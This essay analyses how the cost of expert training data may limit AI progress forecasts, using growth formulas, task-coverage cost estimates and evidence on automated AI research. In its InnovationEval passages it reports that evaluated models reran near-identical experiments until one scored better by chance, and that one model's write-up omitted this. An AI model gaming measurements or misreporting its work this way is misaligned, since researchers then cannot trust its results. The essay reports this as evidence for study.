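Few forecasts of AI progress contain a formula like this one. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) describes the usual method as drawing a line on a graph and extending it. The essay *Situational Awareness* extends "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation, until it reaches a level that might be enough for an automated AI researcher. The scenario *AI 2027* extends the "time horizon" published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. This is the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person.

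These lines have no separate term for expert labor, but they reflect it, because each point is a model trained with the expert data of its time. Developers have been buying more of that data every year, and OpenAI's planned spending on data doubled between 2024 and 2025. Anyone who extends the lines therefore assumes that expert input will keep growing as it has and that more of it will keep helping as much as before. If either assumption fails, the forecast will be wrong. Rising expert costs alone won't break the trend as long as developers are willing to pay them.

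Progress has sped up so far. The best score on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with developers' growing focus on reinforcement learning. This counts against the expectation that the need for experts would already have slowed progress. But training on professional tasks had barely begun in 2024, so some of the faster growth may be a one-time effect of expanding it from almost nothing. Extrapolating from those years would assume that such rapid expansion can continue.

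*AI 2027* is a convenient place to add the missing term. In its simplest form, its extrapolation says

time horizon after t months = time horizon today × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. Suppose each doubling requires the same proportional increase in training. The doubling time is then

d = k / growth in training

where k is a constant. Expert labor enters through the denominator, by way of the growth formula.

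Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. Reaching a working month, or 160 hours, would take 3.3 more doublings. At an illustrative rate of one doubling every six months, that is 20 months. It would take 22 months if growth in training immediately dropped from 1.18 log points to 1.06, the example's entire ten-year slowdown, and more than six years if budgets stopped growing instead.

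That last number is probably too high because the calculation leaves out better algorithms, which developers can find without bigger budgets. The assumption about spending is still the most important one for a forecaster to check.

Checking the forecast also depends on expert labor. Mythos Preview was already at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks, which people have to write and time.

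### The price of covering the economy

Growth rates say little about how much expert data there is to buy. For a rough estimate, we can start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do at work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 923 occupations and 18,797 work tasks in it, such as interpreting laws and regulations or supervising legal assistants. If a developer bought 100 training tasks for each of these, at $1,000 apiece, it would pay

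18,797 × 100 × $1,000 ≈ $1.9 billion

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure adds up to that in about 17 days. Per occupation, the cost is about $2 million.

The price of $1,000 is around the middle of the $200 to $2,000 that developers usually pay now. That range would give a total of $0.4 billion to $3.8 billion. The figure of 100 is a guess, but one case supports it. O*NET lists 22 work tasks for lawyers, and Harvey trained Tenet on about 1,750 legal tasks, or about 80 for each. The training nearly doubled Tenet's success on unseen tasks but left it far from mastering the profession. A developer might need several rounds of training, each with harder tasks.

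Most of this work still seems to be ahead. In Mercor's collection of 29 benchmarks, only 924 of the 18,797 work tasks had at least five test questions. The benchmarks cover much of what lawyers do but hardly any of the work of legal secretaries or court clerks. Mercor warns that its collection is incomplete, and benchmarks are an imperfect guide to the private data that developers train on. If private data has the same gaps, cost is unlikely to be the reason, because $2 million is only 0.4% of annual pay in an occupation whose members together earn $500 million a year.

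Longer tasks change the estimate most. If each training task takes an expert a month (160 hours) at $100 an hour, the total rises to $30 billion. At 1,000 hours per task, it is $188 billion. The supply of expert hours may be a tighter limit than money. At ten hours each, the tasks take 19 million hours, which Mercor's contractors could supply in under two years at their pace in the second quarter of 2026. At 160 hours each, they take 300 million hours, or 30 years at the same pace.

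Tacit knowledge is harder to price. O*NET's entries are very broad, and Epoch AI complains that the first one for computer research scientists could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. O*NET lists 15 work tasks for that occupation, while Epoch AI lists more than 60 for AI research. If every occupation needed four times as many entries, the $1.9 billion would become $7.5 billion.

But some knowledge is specific to one workplace and wouldn't appear on any national list. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background themselves. The best two scored 65% on average. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A developer can't buy training tasks for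 every workplace, so it would have to train models to pick up this knowledge on the job, and nobody knows how many tasks that would take.

Keeping the training tasks up to date as jobs change is cheap. If a fifth of the tasks go out of date every year, replacing them costs about $380 million a year at the original price.

The $1.9 billion figure may also be too high. Many O*NET entries describe manual work, which a language model can't do whatever data the developer buys. Skills also transfer to some extent. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations in which workers judged how well models handled text-based tasks from their own jobs. Across more than 3,000 tasks, they found little evidence of sudden jumps in performance on small groups of tasks, which one might expect if developers had to teach each job separately.

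The expert labor needed for work that people can do in a day or two would therefore plausibly cost a few billion dollars, which large developers can easily afford. But for month-long work across the whole economy, developers would need to hire an estimated 150,000 experts full-time for a year, unless they find a way to need fewer.

### When models keep taking over steps

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models what happens when machines gradually take over the slow work. In the model, an economy produces everything from many tasks that complement one another. Machines do a share β of the tasks and people do the rest. As machines get cheaper, the tasks people still do take up more of total spending, which is Baumol's result. But automation also leaves people with fewer tasks, so more people can work on each.

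If machines are so plentiful that their tasks hold nothing up, output per person is proportional to

(1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1. With σ = 0.5 the exponent is −2, so cutting people's share of the tasks from 20% to 10% quadruples output per person. Each remaining task gets twice as many people, and there are half as many slow tasks to hold up the rest. If people's share of the tasks shrinks by 5% every year, output per person grows about 10% a year, and this can go on indefinitely. If automation stops at 90%, so does this source of growth.

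In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect automation to speed up economic growth only gradually, because the tasks that people still do limit output even after machines do most of the work. They call these tasks weak links.

For expert data, this means replacing the last term of the growth formula with

expert share × (growth in expert pay − rate at which expert hours per unit of training fall)

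Suppose compute and expert work must stay in nearly fixed proportions except where models take over part of the experts' job. To keep experts at 10% of the cost in the ten-year example, expert hours per unit of training would have to fall 31% a year. A task that takes 13 hours of expert time today would have to take about 18 minutes after ten years.

If models took over all the writing and left experts only the three hours of checking, the condition would hold for just under four years. Avoiding the Baumol effect is therefore possible, but it takes continual automation, and each round has to remove part of the remaining work.

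### How far models can automate AI research

Developers could also avoid the problem by having models do AI research. Research discoveries can help models learn more from each expert task or improve them without any new tasks. Better training methods would then add a separate term to the growth formula.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. On Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, a model that "leads" completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. If Anthropic means something similar, people are still involved in the 26%. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

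Even if the 26% took no human time, researchers would still have 74% of the work left, so they could get through at most 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as much. A larger speedup would require help with the remaining work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its researchers' agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and planning made up only a tiny part of what agents did. In line with the weak-link argument, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, along with compute, although the company would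 benefit from being able to say the opposite.

Later figures from OpenAI are just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can make a whole discovery. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 chip-hours to invent a training method. The target was to match the improvement from a recent paper neither had seen, whose method has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 achieved none of that improvement, while Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, or 15% after Epoch AI accounted for how much Sol's method slowed down training.

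Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until one run scored better by chance, and Sol's write-up omitted this. Researchers had to check every result. Developers have the same problem with model-written rubrics, which need the same expensive human checking.

InnovationEval covers only one discovery so far, but another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. Those papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

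Even so, progress at Anthropic has sped up considerably. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7-fold. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was only 1.4-fold.

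The two kinds of evidence can both be right. Agents that can't make a discovery alone can still run the experiments and fix the bugs that take up much of a researcher's week. METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest for developers to train on.

Outsiders can't examine the reasoning in detail because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment to mean that there is no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. That is a fair reading of what METR saw, but a bottleneck may not become visible until the work around it is much faster.

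People also disagree about how much faster research labor would speed up progress, given that experiments need compute. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work five times as fast to double the pace of progress. It attributes an estimate of about eight times to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and reads Anthropic's own estimate as about 40 times. If the 40-times figure is right, automated research would do little to relieve a shortage of expert data. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realize, and that experiments would help more than further modeling.

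### Where three researchers see the weak link

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked three researchers to suppose that superintelligent AI had not transformed the world by 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason. They were making the best case for slow progress, so their answers aren't forecasts.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, described a scenario in which models become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but never generalize well enough to cope with the real world. Developers would then have to buy tasks for every skill, and the coverage estimate would be only the first part of the cost. Millidge thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization.

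John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, expected the limits to come from models' greatest weaknesses, such as poor judgment or an inability to check their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times as productive. InnovationEval supports this fairly directly, because the agents could run experiments but couldn't be trusted to report on them.

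Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, wondered instead how far today's methods are from the best possible way to learn. If those methods are close to a limit of their own, a million automated researchers might find little to improve, and neither more experts nor more compute would solve that.

### Three cases for the 2030s

The growth formula can show how much the disagreement about experts matters. The table reuses the ten-year example, with nearly fixed proportions of compute and expert work. In the second row, models take over the writing immediately, so each task needs three hours of expert time instead of 13. In the third, they also take over the checking, which requires little enough compute to ignore.

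| After ten years | Experts' share of cost | Growth in training if budgets grow 2.4-fold a year | Time for training to double with flat budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts do as much as today | 83% | 2.5-fold a year | 20 years |
| Experts only check | 53% | 2.8-fold a year | Under 5 years |
| Experts aren't needed | 0% | 3.4-fold a year | 2 years |

The three cases are hard to tell apart while budgets grow quickly. If training grew 2.8-fold in a year, an outside observer couldn't tell whether experts had become less necessary or the developer had just raised more money. The cases are very different when budgets are flat.

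The second row seems the best guess for most professional work over the next few years. It assumes that models can do all the writing, though, and vendors' sales suggest they can't yet. The first row is already too pessimistic for skills that a program can check, and the third is too optimistic for legal judgment, at least on current evidence.

But a developer doesn't need every skill to reach the third row at the same time. Timelines depend on which skills complement each other. A model that can program but can't judge a merger is still very useful for programming, so slow progress in law needn't delay progress in software. Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research depend mainly on mathematics, programming and running experiments, where developers can use tests and measurements to grade much of the work. Forecasts of when AI will do most office work depend on many more fields where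 an expert has to judge the work.

Automated research could therefore arrive roughly when the trend lines suggest, with broad automation coming years later. The gap would be shorter if automated researchers found ways to train models on professional judgment with much less expert time. InnovationEval is a reason for caution about expecting this, because even in AI research, where an experiment can measure the result, the models gamed the measurement and people had to detect it.
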